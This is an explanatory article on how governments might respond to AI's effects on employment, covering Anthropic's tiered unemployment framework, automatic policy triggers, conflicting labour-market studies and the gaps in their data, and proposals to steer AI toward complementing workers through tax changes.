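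McAfee's readers raised a harder problem in the comments on his essay. One pointed out that the US Congress would have to respond quickly, and that federal politicians had still done nothing about social media's harm to children after more than a decade. Douglas Elmendorf, who ran the Congressional Budget Office from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. A fast payment system doesn't help much unless Congress votes to use it. Congress could avoid that delay by passing a policy in advance that starts automatically when an economic statistic reaches a set level.

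### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published such a plan, its *Economic Policy Framework*, in June, about a month before the letter. It is a company document, not a statement by the letter's organisers, though Korinek was already working at Anthropic and the framework cites three of his papers. The company recommends different measures for each of three levels of unemployment, which it calls tiers.

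| Unemployment | What Anthropic wants the US government to do |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Extend capital accounts, offer wage insurance and training grants, make licensed occupations easier to enter, and give tax credits to firms that redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Extend unemployment insurance automatically, help workers in hard-hit industries, and pay for basic needs once benefits run out |
| Above historical peaks | Replace income for a large share of workers over the long term and find new taxes to pay for it |

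The unemployment rate was 4.3 per cent when the framework came out (Fortune, 2026), so the measures for 5 per cent are in effect proposals for the present. The rate reached 10 per cent in 2009 and briefly went above 14 per cent in the spring of 2020. Its twentieth-century peak was 25 per cent, in 1933, according to Gizmodo.

Anthropic tries to satisfy both sides by sorting policies by how much harm a mistake would do. It recommends some basic measures whatever happens, including modern unemployment insurance systems and a small government unit to track AI's effects and flag when a response is needed. Cochrane might object to the unit, but neither measure would slow AI down. Anthropic would hold back the expensive programmes until unemployment is high. For the worst case, it lists possible taxes and payments but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

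Capital accounts are an exception to this order. Anthropic wants to start them before any disruption is visible so that the money has time to grow. This is the clearest example of Korinek's argument, but it is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If disruption arrives in a few years, the accounts will have grown very little, and Anthropic admits that they can't make up for job losses that come soon.

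If disruption reached the 10 per cent level and exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would also accept limits on its own market. It would support regulations and incentives to manage how fast firms displace workers, provided that they applied to every firm. *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, a newsletter from the AI economics group Windfall Trust, describes this as conditional support for slowing AI development. Anthropic's wording is narrower. It concerns the "rollout" of AI and the pace of displacement, and a company could slow both while continuing to train more powerful models.

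Preparing for one kind of disruption can also make another kind worse. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which people go back to work, from a lasting fall in the demand for human labour. Nobody will know which has begun when unemployment first reaches 10 per cent. Wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff suit a temporary shock because they tie support to having a job. That would become a problem if most people could no longer find jobs, and Anthropic expects to phase some of these measures out.

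The framework is far more specific than the July letter. It specifies which government should act, dozens of instruments and a trigger. But the trigger is only approximate. It is unclear whether "about 10 per cent" means a single month's unemployment rate or an average over several months, and what should happen at 7 or 8 per cent. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so more than eight million workers would have to lose their jobs to raise the rate from 5 per cent to 10. Anthropic wants responses "calibrated" to the severity of the disruption, which suggests something more gradual than three steps, but it hasn't published a rule that Congress could enact.

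### Insurance and triggers

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the same month as the letter, federal budget economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) weighed waiting against preparing and did not firmly favor either. They considered only taxes and spending, not regulation.

They see an advantage in waiting, because a government can then aim its policy at the problem that actually appears. But collecting and understanding data takes time, and politicians then need more time to agree. Their example is the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports. Much of the policy discussion began only after many of the effects were deeply entrenched. The China shock is a closer parallel to AI than the pandemic, which nobody could miss, because the factory job losses built up over years and fell hardest on particular towns.

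They add a political point that isn't in Korinek's remark. If the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy owners of capital, those owners will gain political power too. By the time the pattern is beyond doubt, they may be able to block any attempt to change it, so waiting could remove some of the options it was supposed to preserve.

They suggest starting small now instead. Congress could set up a limited, modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme that helped workers who lost their jobs to imports, or begin modest public purchases of company stock. If the worst scenarios came true, the government could expand a working programme faster than it could launch a new one. Congress could also pass a law now that would trigger help for displaced workers if unemployment stayed above a set level, or stock purchases if capital's share of national income stayed above a set level.

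The Windfall Trust calls these "no regret" policies, which is a little too generous. Dynan and colleagues call them insurance, and people who buy insurance usually pay for something they never use. Help for displaced workers comes close to fitting the "no regret" label, because trade and technology will keep eliminating jobs whatever happens with AI. Buying shares with borrowed money is risky, though the risk is limited if the purchases are small.

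Most of the argument depends on the cost of preparing, C. They write that evaluating it is "beyond the scope of this paper, but the costs might not be large". That's plausible for the small programmes they have in mind, but they give no value for C, and a reader who shares Cochrane's view of government will assume it is much larger.

Triggers can lower a policy's expected cost. Suppose Congress enacts the $170 billion policy that failed earlier, but has it start only if there is disruption. With a 20 per cent chance of paying, its expected cost falls to $34 billion, which is less than the expected benefit of $100 billion, so the policy passes the test. If an ordinary recession could also trigger it, with another 20 per cent chance, the expected cost doubles to $68 billion, which is still less than the benefit. But if the trigger also works so slowly that half of the avoidable loss has already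 happened, the benefit falls to $50 billion and the policy fails again.

The main criticism of Anthropic's choice of the unemployment rate as a trigger is that it rises late, since companies can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. Anthropic chose the rate because it is familiar, regularly published and a direct measure of the health of the labour market. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the framework, calls high unemployment the single strongest signal that a large part of society isn't sharing in the prosperity AI creates. The Windfall Trust replies that the rate would be a "lagged lower bound" on the number of people affected, and that hiring and participation in the labour force might be better measures.

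The official unemployment rate can understate job losses because it counts only people who are looking for work. In a town with 1,000 people in the labour force and 50 of them unemployed, the rate is 5 per cent. If 60 more people lose their jobs to AI and all keep looking, the rate rises to 11 per cent. If 40 of them give up looking, it rises to only 7.3 per cent, which is too low to activate a policy with a 10 per cent trigger, although the same number of people have lost their jobs. The rate also leaves out a trainee bookkeeper who can't get hired and goes back to college instead.

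The economists' own scenarios show how much this could matter. In the worst one that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI permanently removes 6 per cent of workers from employment over 30 years, but unemployment rises only 2 points because most of them leave the labour force. The rate would go from 4.3 to 6.3 per cent, far below Anthropic's second level. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, economy-wide unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Most people would call that transformative, but the unemployment rate would still be below the 2020 peak and less than half the 1933 peak, so the measures Anthropic reserves for unprecedented unemployment would not begin.

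An unemployment trigger could also be met when AI isn't the cause. In April 2020 unemployment passed 10 per cent because of the pandemic. This hardly matters for income support, since people who have lost their wages need money whatever the cause. But a rule that slows the use of AI would have held back a useful technology in the middle of the pandemic. The more a policy restricts AI, the more its trigger needs to depend on evidence that AI is responsible, which the unemployment rate can't provide.

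The existing American trigger has problems even for income support. Since 1970 a programme called Extended Benefits has lengthened unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can take effect late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. The company wants to make the extension automatic and uniform across the states. Payments would then no longer have to wait for Congress, but they would still have to wait for the data and for state computers to send the money. Anthropic also tells governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income, but it sets no level at which any of them would start a payment.

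## The call for research and better labour-market data

In a New York Times article quoted by Platformer, Erik Brynjolfsson said better data is one of his highest priorities, and the reporter added that different measures were "telling conflicting stories" about AI and jobs. Tom Cunningham's remark about "driving in the fog", in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, describes the same problem. Neither Brynjolfsson nor Cunningham listed the data economists lack, and the letter asks only for people to "understand the economics of transformative AI".

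Researchers would need to find out how jobs, wages and output are changing now, and how much of any change AI caused. They would also need to work out what might happen if AI became far more powerful, which no survey can measure. Even AI's current effects are hard to determine. In the summer of 2026, one group of researchers found that young people in some occupations were falling behind, another found no link between AI use and employment, and a third found that the companies spending most on AI were hiring more.

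### Three findings about jobs

The first finding comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or is doing.

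From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. The exposed jobs therefore had about 19 per cent fewer young workers at the end than if they had kept pace with the others.

About half of this 19 per cent gap, the paper's main result, comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five was dismissed. Firms mainly hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, and young workers left those jobs at a lower rate than before. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by 4 per cent, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no widespread displacement.

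The gap has grown to 19 per cent, from 15 per cent a year earlier on the same measure. Herrera (2026), in *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, quotes a 16 per cent drop from an older version of the paper, but that figure came from a different method and is not directly comparable with the 19 per cent.

Whether AI caused the gap is less clear. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them rather than with them, as one would expect if AI were replacing juniors. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so expensive borrowing is not a good explanation. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as the disruption of their education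 during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. However, adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's own effect, because AI is especially good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach.

The size of the gap is doubtful too. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP records. In the government's American Community Survey the difference was only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, and part of it may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. It is therefore fairly safe to say that young people's employment has weakened in exposed white-collar work, but not that the 19 per cent figure applies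 to the whole country.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a nonpartisan research centre, reported in June 2026 that "measures of AI usage show no connection to changes in employment or unemployment". Its researchers work mainly with the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains the method behind the first edition of their study, from October 2025. They measured how much the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, had changed since ChatGPT came out. Large-scale automation by AI should shrink the most exposed occupations and make the mix change unusually fast, but the mix isn't changing unusually fast. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* puts the pace close to that of the years after 1984, when computers were spreading, and after 1996, when the internet was.

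The Yale and Stanford findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in November 2022 about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Those workers are fewer than 6 per cent of the sample, so an 11 per cent fall in their employment removes about 0.6 per cent of all jobs in it. A change that small would be hard to detect in a study of the whole workforce. It would not show up at all if a software company stopped hiring juniors and took on experienced programmers instead, because programmers' share of employment would stay the same.

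The Current Population Survey doesn't help much with the narrower question either. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried it and found that it included too few young people in each occupation to give a clear answer.

The finding that heavy users of AI hire more comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, and Simon works for Revelio Labs, which estimates companies' staff numbers from online professional profiles. Their combined data covered AI spending and staff numbers at 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The top third of adopters by spending per employee averaged about $34 a month for each employee, and the rest averaged less than $3.

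They compared each adopter with similar firms that adopted AI later. Over the two years after adoption, heavy spenders employed 10.2 per cent more people than the comparison firms and 12 per cent more in entry-level jobs. Light spenders, about 70 per cent of the adopters in the final sample, showed no significant change.

The heavy spenders are unusual companies. They had 27 employees on average, and the typical one was already growing by about 9 per cent a year before it adopted AI, against less than 2 per cent for firms that never adopted it. Comparing them with later adopters removes some but not all of this difference. In 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months that Kharazian and colleagues checked, the two groups' headcounts already differed significantly.

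According to the Windfall Trust, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard replied that the evidence can't show whether AI leads firms to hire or whether growing firms buy AI along with much else. For example, a start-up that has just raised money might hire ten engineers and buy them all AI coding software in the same month. Its AI spending and headcount would rise together, but the investors' money would have caused both.

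Brynjolfsson made a different objection, which would hold even if AI did cause the hiring. He wrote that firms that adopt AI may grow by taking customers from firms that don't, so exposed occupations could still shrink overall. Suppose an accounting firm buys AI, cuts its prices and hires two people, while a rival loses clients and lets five people go. Total employment falls by three. But if the rival is in the comparison group because it adopts AI a year later, the first firm appears to have done better by seven jobs, so the rival's losses make AI look good for employment.

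The Ramp study is good evidence that companies can use a lot of AI and still hire junior workers, but it is little help in predicting whether the economy as a whole will have more jobs for them.

### One job, five exposure scores

Researchers who compare occupations have no agreed way to decide which ones count as exposed to AI. In *AI Exposure* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, describes five measures in current use. In a second Apollo note, *How exposed is your job to AI?* (2026), he writes that the measures agree about hairdressers and dancers but "disagree wildly" about jobs such as tax preparers.

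Measures of a job's exposure to AI use different kinds of evidence. For a tax preparer, one measure uses chat logs to count how often people give Claude the kinds of tasks she does, and another does the same with Microsoft's Copilot. A third relies on experts to judge which of her skills AI could supply in theory. A fourth has ChatGPT rate how useful it would be for each of her tasks. The fifth counts mentions of AI in employers' job advertisements.

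Suppose a tax preparer's job consists of ten tasks, that AI could do nine of them, and that tax preparers currently use it for three (these numbers are invented). She would score 0.9 on a theoretical measure and 0.3 on a measure of use, and neither score would be wrong. She may have good reasons not to use AI for the other six tasks. In the United States, a paid preparer signs the return and can face penalties for mistakes, so checking the AI's work might take her as long as doing it herself.

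Measures of AI's potential use in a job can differ widely from measures of its current use. Kharazian and colleagues cite Anthropic research on computing and mathematical occupations, where AI could in theory do 94 per cent of tasks but only 33 per cent showed meaningful use. The two measures also rank jobs differently. According to Brookings, several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use.

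Another problem with measures of use is that chatbot users are not a representative sample of workers. Someone asking Claude about his own tax return may look like a tax preparer at work in the data. When Yin and Ogut (2026) reweighted one set of estimates to match each occupation's actual share of employment, the estimated effects shrank by 42 to 93 per cent. They also found that data from one company's consumer and business products gave opposite results.

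AI models don't score exposure reliably either. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* tested three leading models on the same tasks with the same scoring instructions. The highest average exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest. The estimated effect on American counties was negative and significant with one model's scores, but positive and not significant with another's.

Still, the choice of measure probably isn't the main reason that studies of jobs disagree. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeated their work with five other measures, and each time employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13 per cent. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, also tried five measures in *AI and Jobs* (2025) and got similar results with all of them. But it used the Current Population Survey and found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations.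 The two groups more likely reached different conclusions because they used different data about different workers.

The measure would matter much more if Congress used it to decide who gets help. Anthropic, for instance, wants to open capital accounts for workers in exposed occupations. A tax preparer could qualify under one definition of exposure and not under another.

### The data that economists lack

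Four kinds of data would settle some of these arguments. The letter doesn't ask for any of them by name. The table is based on an interpretation of what the researchers say they are missing.

| Data | Who would have to act | What exists by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger and faster official surveys | Congress, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics | A monthly household survey that is too small for narrow groups, and a fortnightly business survey that asks about AI |
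| Payroll records linked to AI use | Payroll firms, state governments and the Census Bureau | Anonymous ADP records for approved researchers, and official figures by age and industry |
| Layoff reports that state AI's role | Congress or state legislatures | A bill in the US Senate and a tick-box on a New York form |
| Usage data from AI companies | The companies | Summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI choose to publish |

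Official surveys still differ on how many firms use AI. The Census Bureau put the figure at between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026. The Atlanta Fed (2026), which surveys executives, put it at 78 per cent. Much of the difference comes from how they count firms. Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less, so when the Census Bureau weights firms by their number of employees, its figure rises from 18 to 32 per cent. In November 2025 the bureau also changed its question from whether firms use AI to produce goods or services to whether they use it in any part of the business, so its figures are hard to compare over time.

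These surveys also come out late or include too few young workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had payroll data up to June, but the newest American Community Survey they could compare it with was for 2024. A larger monthly household survey, which Congress would have to fund, would let researchers check the results for young workers without relying on a private company.

This request has support beyond the people who fear job losses. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, believes AI's effect on total employment, if any, is probably positive. Its paper *AI and the Labor Market* still recommends that the Labor Department improve its tracking of AI and the workforce.

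Linking payroll records to records of AI purchases would do more than a bigger survey to show whether AI is reducing junior hiring. ADP removes firms' names before researchers see its payroll records, so Brynjolfsson and his colleagues can't tell which employers bought AI. Ramp can see which firms bought AI but has to estimate their staff numbers from online profiles. With linked records, researchers could check whether the firms that bought AI were the ones that stopped hiring juniors, and what happened to those firms' competitors.

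Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records on every employed person, including age and occupation. The government already has much of this. Employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau combines those reports into national statistics. A 2026 Census Bureau paper used these statistics and found a broadly similar pattern for young workers. But the employers' reports generally leave out occupation, so the bureau could only compare industries. States could require employers to add an occupation code, and the Census Bureau could let researchers use the results in the secure centres where they already work with other confidential records. Employers would have some extra paperwork. No national data set of this kind appears to exist yet.

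Layoff reports are the easiest of the four for a legislature to demand and probably the least informative. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Their bill would require major companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results. The bill does not appear to have passed Congress by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

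The part about unfilled vacancies matters because the Stanford research suggests that most of the change has come through hiring. A company that used to recruit 20 trainees a year and now recruits 5, without laying anyone off, would have nothing to report under a law that covered only layoffs.

But companies may not answer honestly. Herrera describes "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs to look modern, and the opposite, in which they avoid mentioning AI for fear of a public outcry. Oracle said in a June 2026 filing that its layoffs of thousands of people were tied to AI. Amazon cut about 30,000 jobs between late 2025 and early 2026 and says AI was not the reason for most of the cuts, although its chief executive said in 2025 that AI would lead to a leaner workforce. Ara Kharazian of Ramp thinks big technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and that some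 now blame AI for the cuts that followed.

Even a truthful manager might not know how many layoffs AI caused. If a firm lays off 100 people after a bad year, and AI makes it easier to manage without them, she could reasonably report 100, 0 or anything in between.

Since March 2025, New York has required employers who notify the state of a mass layoff to say whether automation was a reason. In the first months, none said it was. Their answers may be accurate, but the state can't tell from the form whether employers have no AI layoffs to report or don't want to admit to them.

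Records of unemployment claims avoid this problem, since nobody has to state a motive. In June 2026 the California Policy Lab found no statewide jump in claims from AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, but it did find more claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed jobs and from exposed workers around San Francisco. Its researchers caution that other changes in the economy could explain the pattern, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*. Other states hold the same kind of records and could publish similar figures without a new law on layoffs, though these would miss people who were never hired.

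AI companies could supply the fourth kind of data on their own, and this is the request that the "technology leaders" addressed in the letter are best placed to meet. Anthropic has published several rounds of figures on the tasks people give to Claude. The Stanford team used them to separate jobs in which AI mostly replaces work from jobs in which it mostly assists. OpenAI reported in a study published in the summer of 2026 that 98 per cent of its employees had used Codex, its coding agent, in the previous month, compared with 17 per cent of users in other organisations and 1 per cent of individual users.

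OpenAI mostly measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The Windfall Trust objects that coding agents use far more tokens per request than chatbots do, so a rise in tokens doesn't show that people are getting more work done. Data on users' occupations and whether they kept the AI's output would be more useful. Companies could publish totals for each occupation without identifying any customers.

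Cunningham and several co-authors have also asked AI companies to disclose how much computing power they use for training, running models and experiments, and how many staff they employ. With those figures, the researchers could better estimate whether AI will speed up its own development. That question bears more directly on "transformative AI" than payroll records do, because payroll records can only show what today's systems are doing. So far the companies decide for themselves what to release.

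### More papers or more access

John Cochrane doubts that economists need encouragement to study AI. On the Cato Institute podcast, he said that the whole profession was already working on the subject and that the Stanford lab produced nothing but papers on it, so he suspected a bid for subsidies. He asked what market failure was stopping the research.

Cochrane is right that there are plenty of papers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite about two dozen recent studies of questions close to their own, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. A funder would probably learn very little from another study of the Current Population Survey that used a sixth measure of exposure. If the letter asked only for more studies like these, Cochrane's objection would be hard to answer.

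But money doesn't give researchers access to records that companies or agencies hold. An economist with an unlimited budget still couldn't look up which of ADP's clients had bought AI. Ramp was advertising its own work when it said that, before its study, "no one has had the right dataset" (Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*), but its point about access is fair.

Cochrane's question about market failure also has a reasonable answer. When a payroll company shares its records, the benefit goes mostly to others, such as students choosing a degree and legislators deciding whether to extend unemployment pay. The company pays to prepare the data and risks upsetting its clients. Economists would therefore expect it to share less than would be best for everyone, just as they expect private firms to do too little basic research. Cochrane said on the podcast that government had done a good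 job on some basic research.

He could reply that companies are sharing data anyway. ADP gave the Stanford team its records and helps fund the lab, and the lab updates its public Canaries Dashboard every month. Lichtenberg reports that the dashboard covers 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Anyone can download the results by occupation.

This is valuable, but the companies choose who sees the underlying records and which questions they can ask. Some also have a stake in the answer. Ramp titled its announcement "Companies hire more after AI adoption", although its study found this only for the minority that spent heavily. Anthropic, which publishes figures on how people use Claude, also sells Claude.

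Outsiders can't fully check the work either, because the Stanford team isn't allowed to release ADP's records. When the team improved how it matched job titles to occupations for the August revision, the main pattern remained, but estimates comparing workers within the same firm became more sensitive to technical choices. The team disclosed this in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. With access to the records, other economists could look for such problems themselves.

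Cochrane's second argument is that economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies, and that effort spent on what "nobody can know" is wasted. Better data doesn't answer this objection, because even perfect records for 2026 wouldn't show what AI will do to tax preparers in 2032. Brookings partly agrees, and calls even the most robust findings about AI's current effects weak signals about the future, since the technology is changing so quickly.

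Better labour-market data would help people notice a change soon after it began. Policies that start automatically at a set level of unemployment or hiring depend on this, and so does Cochrane's advice that governments wait and see. He supports that advice by pointing out that AI is visible everywhere "except in the productivity statistics and the labor force statistics". But those national statistics could hardly show a loss as small as the one in the ADP records, so someone who wants to react to problems as they appear needs better data as much as Brynjolfsson does.

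## The call to steer AI with incentives and guardrails

In the letter's closing clause, the signatories call for steering AI "in a direction that complements humans" rather than replaces them. Three of them, all at MIT, had already written the fullest account of what that could involve. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argued that firms have reasons to build and buy too much AI that replaces workers and too little that makes workers' skills more valuable, and proposed nine ways for governments to change that. Signing the July letter did not mean endorsing these proposals, but they are the best guide to what the signatories most committed to steering have in mind.

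### How automation can raise output and lower pay

Economists in this field often treat the economy as a list of tasks, such as wiring a building or checking a tax return. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, customers spend the same amount on each, and people do 60 of them. Workers then receive 60 per cent of all income, and this percentage is called the labour share. If 100 workers help to produce $10 million a year, they share $6 million and earn $60,000 each on average.

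Now machines take over 10 of the 60 tasks. People do 50 of the 100, and the labour share falls to 50 per cent. What happens to pay depends on how much output grows:

average wage = labour share × output ÷ number of workers

The average wage rises only if half of total output is more than $6 million, so output has to grow by more than 20 per cent. If it grows by 10 per cent, to $11 million, the average wage falls to $55,000 even though the economy is richer. If it grows by 30 per cent, the average wage rises to $65,000.

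Suppose machines take over ten tasks that make up a tenth of all costs, and do them for a fifth less than people did. Total costs then fall by only about 2 per cent, and output rises by about 2 per cent. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) call this "so-so automation". The machines are just cheap enough to replace people at these tasks, but they don't make anyone much better off.

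The labour share recovers when people get new tasks. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks, and machines then take over 10 of those, leaving people with 50 per cent. If 25 new tasks appear that only people can do, people do 75 of 125, or 60 per cent again. It takes 25 new tasks to make up for 10 automated ones because each new task also increases the total. If the new tasks replaced ones that machines did, 10 would be enough.

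History fits this account fairly well. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson report that labour's share of the value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 per cent between 1981 and 2016, as automation spread. But labour's share of the national economy rose in the first eight decades of the twentieth century, even though machines were taking over tasks then too. The three economists attribute most of that rise to new tasks. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But after 1980, much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial, and factory workers who lost their jobs to robots often lacked the education for it.

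The sums above assume that customers spend the same amount on every task, however cheap it becomes. If customers instead spent less on tasks done by machines and more on tasks still done by people, workers would keep more than half of income. The sums also assume that everyone whose task disappears finds other work, and an average wage doesn't show who gained and who lost.

The 2 per cent figure also assumes a fixed stock of machines. If investors kept supplying more machines without asking for a higher return, output would keep growing, and in this model average wages would eventually rise. Economists can therefore accept the model and still disagree about how much harm automation does.

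### Which technologies help workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Workers earn high pay for their expertise only if a job needs it and few people have it. American air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

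They sort technologies into five types and illustrate them with an electrician's work. An electric cable stripper makes her faster at what she already does, and a better model makes the machine faster. The effect of both on her pay is uncertain, because cabling also becomes cheaper. A robot that installs cable does her work for her. Fibre-optic networks create work that no electrician did before.

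The fifth type lets people with less training do what once took an expert. A technician with a clip-on oxygen meter can take a reading that used to require a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse to interpret it. This benefits the technician but makes the experts' skills somewhat less scarce.

On this view, only technologies that create new tasks are clearly good for workers. The three economists imagine an AI tool that trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that job yet, so the retrained mechanics wouldn't take work from others. The economists admit that such tools may be rare.

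This result annoyed the economist Joshua Gans, who points out in *WTF is pro-Worker AI?* that education also gives people skills that used to be scarce. Literate people once earned a premium that mass schooling destroyed, but nobody calls schools bad for workers. Gans sees a contradiction in wanting a technology to both spread a capability and make it more valuable.

Gans has found a real problem that also affects the letter, whose signatories want AI that "complements humans" but don't say which humans. An AI tool that lets a newly qualified mechanic diagnose difficult faults, for example, complements him but competes with veteran mechanics.

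Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the letter's organisers, had made a related argument about power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine was intelligent by seeing whether it could pass for a person. Brynjolfsson warned against making such imitation the goal of AI research. He argued that when machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose bargaining power, and with it the ability to insist on a share of what the machines produce. If AI instead extends what workers can do, employers still need them.

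Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation limits how rich a society can become. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed then, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. He sees great benefits in both kinds of AI, but argues that researchers, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate.

### Why firms might automate too much

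Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had named several market failures five months before John Cochrane made his main charge against the signatories, which was that nobody had named one.

Their clearest case concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because they share in the profits of a successful product. Suppose a specialist earns $100,000 but could earn only $70,000 at another firm, and a machine can do her work for $85,000 (the numbers are invented). If her employer replaces her, it saves $15,000 by taking her share of the profits, and she loses $30,000. The economy is $15,000 worse off, because it now spends $85,000 on a machine to free up a worker who produces only $70,000 elsewhere.

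This is a market failure in Cochrane's sense, and the three economists cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that firms do aim automation at such well-paid tasks. But a regulator still wouldn't know which machines to discourage. To see that the $85,000 machine was wasteful, the regulator would need to know what the specialist could earn elsewhere.

The other explanations are weaker. AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Managers in firms with hostile unions may want to depend less on their staff. Many AI researchers regard artificial general intelligence as the highest goal of their field, which draws talent towards replacing people. These explanations are plausible, but the three economists concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation,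 and that firms might avoid pro-worker AI simply because it is less profitable.

In the abstract published by the Brookings Institution, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the one on the National Bureau of Economic Research's page, they write that the failures "may lead to underinvestment". Their evidence supports only the second wording.

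### Taxes on people and on machines

The best-documented distortion comes from the government. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, while the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to about 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reforms. Roughly half of the fall came from more generous depreciation rules, which let a firm deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profit sooner than the machine wears out. No newer estimate by the same method appears to exist, but Congress made a full immediate deduction permanent in 2025, so the gap between the rates on labour and equipment has probably not closed.

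A firm might have to choose between hiring a bookkeeper and buying software to do the same work. The bookkeeper wants $42,000 a year after tax, so with a 30 per cent tax on labour she costs the firm $60,000. The software costs $46,000 a year to maintain and replace, and its investors want a yearly return of $9,500 after tax. With a 5 per cent tax on that return, the software costs the firm $56,000, so the firm buys it.

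Without taxes, the bookkeeper would have cost $42,000 and the software $55,500. The tax system has made the more expensive option look $4,000 cheaper.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. At those rates the bookkeeper would cost the firm about $51,000 and the software about $59,000, so the firm would hire her. If the software cost only $30,000 a year, the firm would buy it under either set of taxes, and the three economists would support that choice.

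They estimate that moving the whole country to these rates would raise employment by 4 per cent and the labour share by 0.8 of a percentage point. The welfare gain would be equivalent to only a 0.38 per cent increase in consumption. On these figures the reform is worthwhile, but it would do little to change the direction of a technology.

They also considered adding a tax on using machines for tasks in which people have a comparative advantage, if Congress would not change the rates that much. With a tax of about 10 per cent, firms would automate such a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10 per cent, and employment would rise by 1.1 per cent. The tax is meant to discourage so-so automation without discouraging use of the best machines. However, tax officials would have to decide which tasks people have a comparative advantage in.

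A higher tax on all equipment and software avoids that problem, but it raises the price of software that sorts receipts for the bookkeeper as well as software that replaces her. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo cite a study by other researchers that weakens the case for such a tax. It compared American counties where firms benefited a lot from faster tax write-offs for machines with counties where they benefited less. Investment rose by 3.3 per cent more in the first group, and employment by 2 per cent more, with no change in wages. Some of those jobs may have been drawn from other counties, but the tax breaks did not reduce local employment.

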